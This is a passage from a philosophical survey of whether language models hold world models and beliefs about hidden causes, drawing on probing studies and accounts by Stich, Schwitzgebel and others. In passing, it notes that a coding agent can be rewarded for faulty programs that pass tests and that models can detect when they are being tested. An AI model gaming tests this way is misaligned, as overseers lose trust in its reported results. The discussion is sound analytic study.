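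In *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, Teoharie (2026, *Philosophies*) agrees with Pezzulo and colleagues that language models do not operate under the free-energy principle. If they did, they might fall into the dark room problem, in which a system seeks out situations where nothing happens because these are the easiest to predict. A chatbot with this problem would steer its users to stop sending messages. Teoharie also notes that chatbots generate their own replies and do not mainly predict what the user will type. This is less true of pre-training, where all the text comes from outside the model and includes both sides of written conversations.

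Teoharie nevertheless argues that language models have a partial, second-hand model of the world, because people built their world models by acting, their writing reflects those models, and training on the writing transfers part of them. A person can learn from a friend that it is raining and take an umbrella, though nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description. Teoharie cites a study that compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for qualities unrelated to the senses, less close for sensory qualities and least close for qualities related to movement, as one would expect if their world model came through language.

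Much of this argument depends on the assumption that similar behaviour indicates similar internal models. The example of the lookup table for noughts and crosses calls that assumption into question. Critics also dispute what the transfer achieves. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models inherit structure from people whose words are connected to the world, but denies that the models gain such a connection themselves. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that inheritance may connect a model's words to earlier human uses without explaining how the model's internal organisation uses that connection. In the case of hidden causes, probes and interventions examine that organisation.

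### Tools and reinforcement learning

Many language models now work as agents that use tools. A coding agent edits a program, runs its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The messages depend on the agent's edits, so its actions affect what it observes next within a single task. This answers part of the objection from passivity, even though the weights stay fixed while the agent works.

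Reinforcement learning can also change the weights according to the results. In simplified form, the two kinds of training change the weights in proportion to

pre-training: ∇ log p(token in the training text)

reinforcement learning: R × ∇ log p(token the model chose).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more probable, and R is a score for the outcome. In pre-training, an estimate of a bug in a program helps only if it improves the prediction of what a programmer wrote. If R depends on whether the repaired program works, an accurate estimate helps because the bug is real, which makes the agent more like the frog, whose reward comes from the fly.

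Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning on people's ratings. If raters reward truthful answers, the model gains the function of producing them, and a false answer fails by the standard of its training. Williams agrees that such training gives a model tasks beyond predicting text.

But training on a score raises the problem of distance again. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if they had not heard that Poland had a new capital, they would still reward "Warsaw". A coding agent's score may depend on passing tests, and a faulty program can sometimes pass them. Training then selects states for tracking the raters' beliefs or the contents of the tests, at least where these differ from the truth. A reward for true answers also does not select a state for tracking the author of a text unless identifying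 the author helps to earn the reward.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that giving a language model a body does not by itself solve the problem. On teleological theories, a body matters only if the results of its actions shaped the model's states. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps, which a robot carries out. The developers did not train the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so the robot's contact with the world gave the model's states no new function. By contrast, another system learned the names of objects in a virtual room by looking at them and earning rewards for picking up the right ones.

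Reinforcement learning weakens the objection that models only predict, but it does not turn them into the agents that the free-energy principle describes. A coding agent learns to raise a score, which may require it to seek surprising information. Supporters of active inference can describe a goal as a sensation that the agent predicts and then brings about, but developers do not usually define the score that way.

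### Experiments that could separate the readings

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the structure of the world or of language, using cases where the two differ. For example, "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra", the capital, does. Researchers would shift the model's activations towards the true pattern of countries and capitals, and separately towards the pattern of words that occur together. The shift that improved performance more would indicate which structure the model uses. Performance should mean the probability the model gives to the actual text if it has only been pre-trained, and correct answers if it has been rewarded for truth.

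Chen and colleagues (2023) partly tested this in a study of place names. When they moved activations away from the values that matched a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving the activations closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the study scored purely pre-trained models on whether their answers were true and didn't test a rival structure based on word use, so its results can't show whether the states are about causes or only about tokens.

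For hidden causes, a stronger test would introduce a new effect. Suppose a network learns from text in which a cause that never appears produces effects A, B and C, each matching it 80% of the time. Researchers then add a fourth effect, D, and train the network briefly on texts that pair D only with A, where the two match 68% of the time. If the network connects D to an existing estimate of the cause, it should immediately give B a 68% chance of matching D. If it has learned only separate associations between tokens, it should keep that chance near 50%. The orbit study's result was of the second kind, because a network that predicted positions almost perfectly did not apply a consistent law of force to a new task.

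Success on this test would be evidence that the model represents the cause rather than a collection of separate forecasts. A critic could still call the shared state a compressed forecast, but that forecast would have to cover a combination of tokens that never occurred in training.

Researchers could test the claim that grounding requires action by comparing an active learner with a passive one. One network would choose actions in a simulated world, and the other would learn to predict a recording of the same actions and observations. Researchers would then change something in the world and compare how well each network's internal states tracked the hidden causes and guided its predictions. If only the active network adjusted correctly, the result would support Pezzulo and colleagues' position. If both did equally well, the benefit would seem to come from the information that actions produce,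 which a passive learner can also use, rather than from acting itself.

Testing Teoharie's second-hand model requires cases in which writers are wrong. Williams imagines a model that predicts the answer of someone who knows little geography by starting from the true capital and moving away from it. If editing the model's record of the true capital also systematically changed its predictions for misinformed writers, this would suggest that it uses a model of the world to predict text. If the edit changed only its predictions for well-informed writers, the model might instead keep separate records of what different people tend to write.

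## Whether such states count as beliefs

A state can represent the writer of a text, or the state of a generator, without being a belief. Many brain states carry information and shape what people think, but nobody would ordinarily call them beliefs. Stich (1978) named these states "subdoxastic" in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* and asked what distinguishes them from beliefs.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

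One of Stich's examples is depth perception. In an experiment by Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part in front of or behind the rest, and believed that it looked that way. Their visual systems must have measured the difference between the two images, but the people could not report it or say why they saw depth.

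According to Stich, beliefs have two features that such measurements lack. Beliefs are accessible, meaning that a person can normally become conscious of a belief and report it when asked. They are also inferentially integrated, meaning that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones.

Suppose a speaker's brain stores a grammatical rule, and the speaker comes to believe that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not integrated with the speaker's beliefs and so cannot serve as a premise. A linguist who explicitly believed the rule would draw that conclusion at once. Beliefs can also come from many sources. Someone could learn from a friend or an instrument that a dot is out of place on one retina, but the visual system's record of this comes only from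 the eyes.

Gilbert Harman argued that perception is inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as a premise in an inference is a belief. On that view, even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agrees that early vision may involve inference but holds that states other than beliefs can take part in it. A state of a neural network that changes exactly as Bayes's rule requires may therefore be part of an inference, but on Stich's account this does not make it a belief.

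### Comparing a posterior with early vision

The posterior in a transformer trained on Mess3, the generator with three hidden states, resembles an early stage of vision. Only tokens can change it, and it affects only forecasts of tokens. But the network has no wider set of beliefs from which the posterior could be cut off, so the posterior is more like the visual system of an animal that has no beliefs.

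Other small networks use their estimates in more ways. The estimate of a common cause affects forecasts of two variables, and Othello-GPT's record of the board affects forecasts of many different moves. But none of these networks can combine its estimate with an arbitrary new premise.

Large language models can receive information in words and answer questions, so both of Stich's tests apply to them, at least if we count reporting as a form of access and set consciousness aside. The evidence on reporting is mixed. Steering a model's record of a story's mood changed its later ratings of that mood. But many models whose activations distinguished tests from ordinary prompts were poor at labeling them correctly.

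A correct report may also be misleading. In experiments by Hess, men found a woman more attractive in the photograph where her pupils were enlarged, but generally could not say how the two pictures differed. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich suggests that such a question would lead them to form a new belief rather than reveal an existing one. Similarly, a model that is asked who wrote a text may work out the answer only then, by attending to the text again.

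Experimenters could test integration by adapting the example about Chomsky. They would give a model a text whose wording suggests but doesn't state that the writer is French. They would then add an arbitrary rule, for example that the code word is "lamp" if the writer is French and "chair" otherwise, and ask for the code word. They would also have to edit the model's earlier estimate of the writer's nationality and see whether the code word changed, because the model could answer correctly by inferring the nationality afresh.

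Another test is whether different kinds of evidence affect the same state. If a model believes that a writer is French, a statement that the writer is French should affect the same state as French turns of phrase do. Results from the model trained to mark suspected tests with a special sign suggest this kind of integration, because a plain statement about the setting overrode the evidence from the question's format. The coin-toss experiments suggest otherwise, because models gave the same tosses different weights depending on whether the prompt listed them or gave only the totals.

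### Four criteria and why each is insufficient

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a different standard with four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Consciousness is not among them, and none of the four is enough without the others.

**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Otherwise, attributing beliefs to the model does not help explain its success. But researchers can measure accuracy only with statements whose truth is settled, and among such statements many other properties correlate with truth. A probe that seems to detect true statements may instead be detecting statements that are easy to verify online.

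Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how easily this happens. They followed Azaria and Mitchell's method to train probes on true and false statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", then tested them on negated statements. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the fourth-from-last layer of LLaMA 30B.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
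|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. Even then, the probes did only a little better than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would score about 18% on the negated facts. The probe scored 37.3%, so it seems to have responded to negation, but not in the way a representation of truth should.

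**Coherence** means that the representation obeys logic and probability, gives the same answer when a sentence is rephrased, and extends to combinations of sentences. Burns and colleagues used part of this requirement to train probes without telling them which statements were true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a statement and its negation, and penalises the probe by

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²,

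where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to the two. The first term is zero if they add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every sentence without "not" a probability of 1 and every sentence with "not" 0. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this result at the last layer, where their probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55%. More demanding tests of coherence would not solve the problem, because the probabilities that a statement is "true and widely believed" and that it is "false or not widely believed" also add up to one.

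**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Without it, researchers could not use a probe to find out what a model believes about a new subject. But a uniform representation may have nothing to do with belief. For example, the same method might decode which language a text is written in, whatever the text is about.

**Use** means that the model relies on the representation in the way an agent relies on beliefs. Reliance alone is not enough, since a model may also rely on a record of whether a noun is plural, which nobody would call a belief about the world. The right kind of use is hard to specify because true beliefs would help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, though the two models would produce quite different output.

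Levinstein and Herrmann explain why an accurate probe must be backed by evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose your uncle's predictions about share prices are always wrong. You could forecast well by reversing them, but he would not believe your forecasts or act on them. A probe likewise learns to turn activations into correct answers, regardless of how the model uses those activations. In the Mess3 experiments, the probe that read the posterior most accurately relied on directions that had almost no effect on the network's output.

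### Later tests of truth probes

The failure on negation may have a simple cause. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two relevant directions in models' activations. One follows truth in general, and the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, and affirmative as +1 and negated as −1, the two directions correspond roughly to

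truth and truth × polarity.

The two are equal for every affirmative statement, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate them. They are opposite for negated statements, so a probe that relies mainly on the second will do worse than chance on those.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. When the training data covered varied subjects, the directions for truth were consistent across those subjects. Single attention heads gave especially encouraging results. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

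Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined coherence more closely. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which

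probability of P given x > the model's threshold for belief.

They estimated these probabilities by probing the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs they measured were perfectly coherent. But most were close, and typical adjustments of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability would have made them coherent. In 30 of 36 combinations, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than equally probable but more stable ones did. The difference exceeded the statistical uncertainty in only 11 of those 30.

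These studies concern the truth of statements, not the causes of the input. The two are easy to confuse because a model given "The earth is flat" might register both that the sentence is false and that its writer believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann include "believed by person X" in their list of properties that a probe could mistake for truth. In a study of hidden causes, that property may be the right one to find. Good results from truth probes therefore do not apply to states that track writers or generators.

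### Applying the criteria to hidden causes

Of the criteria for belief, these states best meet accuracy, at least in small networks. Truth probes need statements whose truth is already settled, but an experimenter who writes the generator can calculate the right degree of belief for every input. The Mess3 network's activations matched those values closely. In more natural text, the student transformer's estimates of the planted variable were far better than guessing but well short of the ideal. When a pretrained model processes human-written text, the right degree of belief usually can't be calculated exactly, so its accuracy can't be checked in this way.

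Coherence needs careful testing because the method guarantees some of it. If the target probabilities always add up to one, the fitted values from ordinary regression with a constant term also add up to one, whatever the network does. The joint dependency intervention is more informative, because the network's two forecasts stayed roughly consistent with each other after an edit. Larger models were less coherent on the coin tosses.

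Few of the experiments test whether a model's estimates extend to combinations of claims. A transformer with a factored representation would be partly unable to estimate combinations whenever the factors are correlated, because the representation omits those correlations.

Uniformity is the weakest point. There is no reason to expect a writer's mood and the owner of an Othello disc to share a direction in the activations, and a network trained on one generator has only one subject. A fairer requirement is that the same cause be decodable in the same way from different kinds of text. Probes that detect whether a model is being tested often fail even that, since some respond to the layout of benchmark questions. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available tools. A better decoding method might find a common scheme that current probes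 miss.

The evidence that networks use these states is strong for Othello-GPT and the common-cause networks, where edits to the states changed the forecasts as a changed belief should. The evidence is uneven for pretrained models. In some of them a posterior can be decoded, but no edit to it changed the forecasts in that way. The best cases in small networks meet three of the four criteria to a high degree, but only in a very small domain. The states of large models meet those criteria less fully, to an extent that varies with the model and the cause.

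### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Many philosophers would not look for belief in activations. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, look only at a system's behaviour and surroundings. Herrmann and Levinstein describe Davidson's starting point, the principle of charity. Under this principle, someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language must assume the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

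In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) outline an argument of this kind by Cappelen and Dever. People who use chatbots constantly say that a chatbot answered a question. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if whoever answers has certain beliefs and intentions. So if we are justified in saying that the chatbot answers, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs.

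One objection to interpretationism comes from Ned Block's 1981 example of a machine that could behave intelligently by looking up its replies in a giant table of all possible conversations. Many people feel that such a machine would believe nothing. Millière and Buckner reply that language models are not machines of this kind, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This reply defends language models but not interpretationism, which may still imply that Block's machine has beliefs.

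Another objection is that a model's answers change too much with the wording of the prompt to support any stable interpretation. This was a serious problem for earlier models but is less serious for the strongest recent ones, whose judgments, bets and decisions Smolin and Wilder could largely predict from a single number. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder treats that question as part of a search for the right high-level abstractions to describe how models make decisions and draw inferences.

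Interpretationism gives a clearer answer for large models than for small ones on whether they have beliefs about hidden causes. If a model votes against a player in Werewolf, warns others about that player and bets accordingly, the simplest interpretation is that it believes the player is a werewolf. The Mess3 network only forecasts tokens, so an interpreter could describe its forecasts as beliefs about a hidden state or simply as expectations about tokens. If two generators produce exactly the same text, nothing in the network's behaviour could show which one its beliefs are about.

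Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also denies that belief depends on internal structure. He holds that believing something, like being an extravert, consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever kind of brain produces it. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, avoid wearing them and feel some revulsion on seeing them.

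Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone has a belief depends on how they are disposed to act, feel and reason, not on their internal structure. He imagines two friends who are alike in all these dispositions but have different internal structures. If we called one friend's states "beliefs" and the other's "schmeliefs", we would immediately want a third word for what they had in common, which is what we now use "belief" to mean.

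Because the pattern includes feelings and other conscious experiences, a system without consciousness would at best be a borderline case. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", pronounced without the asterisk by anyone in a hurry, for the pattern without its conscious part. A language model believes* something if it

- says so consistently when asked
- says things that fit with it when it is relevant
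- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- draws the obvious conclusions from it
- keeps to it unless new evidence comes in.

He judged that models did not meet these conditions in general, though they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. His examples date from March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Models have improved greatly since then, so his conditions are now more useful than his judgment.

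On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, a language model could meet the conditions for a belief about a hidden cause of its input. For example, it might generate text saying that the writer seems to be a child, use simpler words in reply, and revise that assessment if the writer mentions a mortgage. The Mess3 network could not meet the conditions, because nobody can ask it questions. Critics object that dispositional accounts ignore the science of how minds work. Schwitzgebel replies that research on internal structure is valuable but describes particular kinds of believer, and that belief in general should not depend on the details of human brains. Probes and interventions are still useful on his account because they can help predict whether a disposition will hold in untested situations.

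### Truth as the standard of correctness

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a model's states may represent the world, but deny that a purely pretrained model has beliefs, because beliefs have a particular standard of correctness under which a false belief is defective. By contrast, if you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your imagining is not defective just because it is false.

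Some argue that a state in a pretrained model works as it should if it helps to predict the training text. A simple but false model of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better than a true one. On this view, such states are not beliefs, because a false belief is defective. Fine-tuning can make truth the standard if people reward true answers, and so can adding a camera or training on text that developers select for its truth.

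Hofweber and colleagues' argument is more careful than the common argument that language models have no beliefs because they only predict tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann answer the common argument by pointing out that a system may track the truth as a means to another goal. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because it helps. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a model might track the truth, because they deny only that truth is what its states are supposed to achieve.

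If natural selection for reproduction can produce states whose standard of correctness is truth, anyone who denies that gradient descent for prediction can do the same needs to explain the difference. One possible answer is that human beliefs get this standard from something other than natural selection, such as the way people criticise one another's mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues say that the exact requirements are unclear.

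For hidden causes, the standards of truth and prediction rarely conflict, because an accurate estimate of who wrote a text usually improves prediction. They do conflict when different generators produce the same text. A network that represented the wrong one of the three-state and four-state programs described earlier would be mistaken by the standard of truth but not by the standard of prediction, because the error would not increase its training loss.

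Hofweber and colleagues also argue that we should not require a pretrained model to be logically coherent, since its training text is full of contradictions. This argument is less convincing for beliefs about causes. It is consistent that one writer thinks the earth is flat and another thinks it is round, so a model that estimates who is writing has a coherent subject even if the writers contradict one another.

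To measure how strongly a model believes something, they propose

credence in p = a / (a + d),

where a is the total probability the model gives to ways of saying yes to "Is it the case that p?", and d is the total for ways of saying no. If a model gives 0.6 to saying yes, 0.2 to saying no and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.75. Researchers could compare this number with a posterior decoded from the activations. But for a model with only pre-training, it is a forecast of how a text would continue after the question, and depends on who the model expects to answer. The measure also fails for a model that lies.

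### Belief and acceptance

According to Friedman and Duede, a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still not be a belief. It could instead be an acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept a client's innocence for a trial. The assumption will guide the barrister's arguments throughout, and the arguments will be coherent, but the barrister may drop the assumption when deciding whether to lend the client money.

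Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, from acceptances, which also depend on what is at stake. A probe that reads activations on one set of sentences cannot detect this difference. They conclude that researchers need to study behaviour across many situations as well as use internal methods.

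Researchers could test this objection by keeping the evidence the same, varying how serious a mistake would be, and checking whether the decoded estimate and the decision change. If a model believed that a user was probably a child, higher stakes should make it more cautious without changing the estimate. If it only accepted this, the estimate might change too. Smolin and Wilder partly ran this test without examining the models' internal states. They varied the stated seriousness of mistakes and could still explain the strongest models' choices with one number per case.

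Stability across contexts is a poor test of whether a model's estimates of hidden causes are beliefs. A model that classifies one writer as French and the next as Japanese has not revised its estimate, because the two estimates are about different people. The right comparison keeps the source the same and changes the task. The distinction between the effects of evidence and of practical stakes hardly applies to a network trained on Mess3, because the network has no such stakes that could affect its estimate.

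### Who would hold the belief

A person keeps beliefs from one day to the next, but a model's estimate of who wrote a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs could change during training, as its weights change, or within a conversation, as it reads. They hesitate to require stability during training. They think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but leave the question open.

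One possibility is that the weights hold the beliefs. They persist between conversations but contain no estimate of who wrote the current text. The same weights can also serve thousands of conversations at once, and what the model infers in one is not available in the others. By Stich's test of integration, estimates made in different conversations do not belong to one body of beliefs.

An estimate that a model forms during a single conversation is a better candidate for belief, because it can combine with other information in the text and affect later replies. Its short duration does not by itself disqualify it. A person may believe for two minutes that a stranger on the telephone is annoyed, and forget the call by evening. But that person could have remembered the belief, connected it with another call or told a friend the next day. An estimate confined to one context has fewer possible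 uses, so by Stich's standard it is less like an ordinary belief, even if it is just as accurate.

It is also uncertain whether these states persist within a conversation. In some experiments, transformers seemed to rebuild their estimates from the earlier text instead of carrying them forward. This matters if a belief has to be a stored state. It would matter much less on Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, because a model that reliably reconstructs the same estimate has the same dispositions as one that stores it.

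The third candidate is a persona, the character in whose voice the model writes. Fine-tuning gives most chatbots a standard persona, the assistant, and it is natural to say that the assistant believes the user is upset. Estimates about other people can be attributed to the persona in this way, but the model's estimate of which character is speaking cannot. Suppose a model continues an anonymous diary and has to infer whether the diarist is a soldier or a nurse. The diarist already knows, so the uncertainty is not the diarist's. The persona is one of the causes the model has to estimate, and that estimate must belong to the process that produces the text, if it belongs to anything.

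Likewise, to say that the model shares the belief of the mistaken witness described earlier, we would need evidence that it relies on the witness's version of events outside the witness's statement, for example when it writes the judge's summary of what happened.

The table applies each account to states that track hidden causes. Most of the philosophers did not discuss such states, so the verdicts are inferred from their standards and the evidence.

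| Account | What belief requires | Small trained networks | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stich | Conscious access and free use in inference | No, because the estimates affect only a few kinds of forecast | Undecided, because models can report some estimates but their integration is uneven |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each to a degree | Belief-like in the best cases, but within one narrow subject | Belief-like to a lesser and varying degree |
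| Interpretationism | Behaviour that belief explains best | No clear verdict, because forecasts allow several interpretations | Yes, where answers and choices fit a single estimate |
| Schwitzgebel on belief | The right dispositions, including conscious ones | No | Borderline at best, unless the models are conscious |
| Schwitzgebel on belief* | The right dispositions, without the conscious ones | No, because the networks cannot answer questions or draw varied conclusions | Yes, for estimates that a model states and uses consistently |
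| Hofweber and colleagues | Truth as the standard of correctness | No, because training rewards only prediction | No after pre-training alone, but possibly after training for truth |
| Friedman and Duede | Response to evidence, and stability across contexts and stakes | The test hardly applies | Undecided without tests of behaviour in varied situations |
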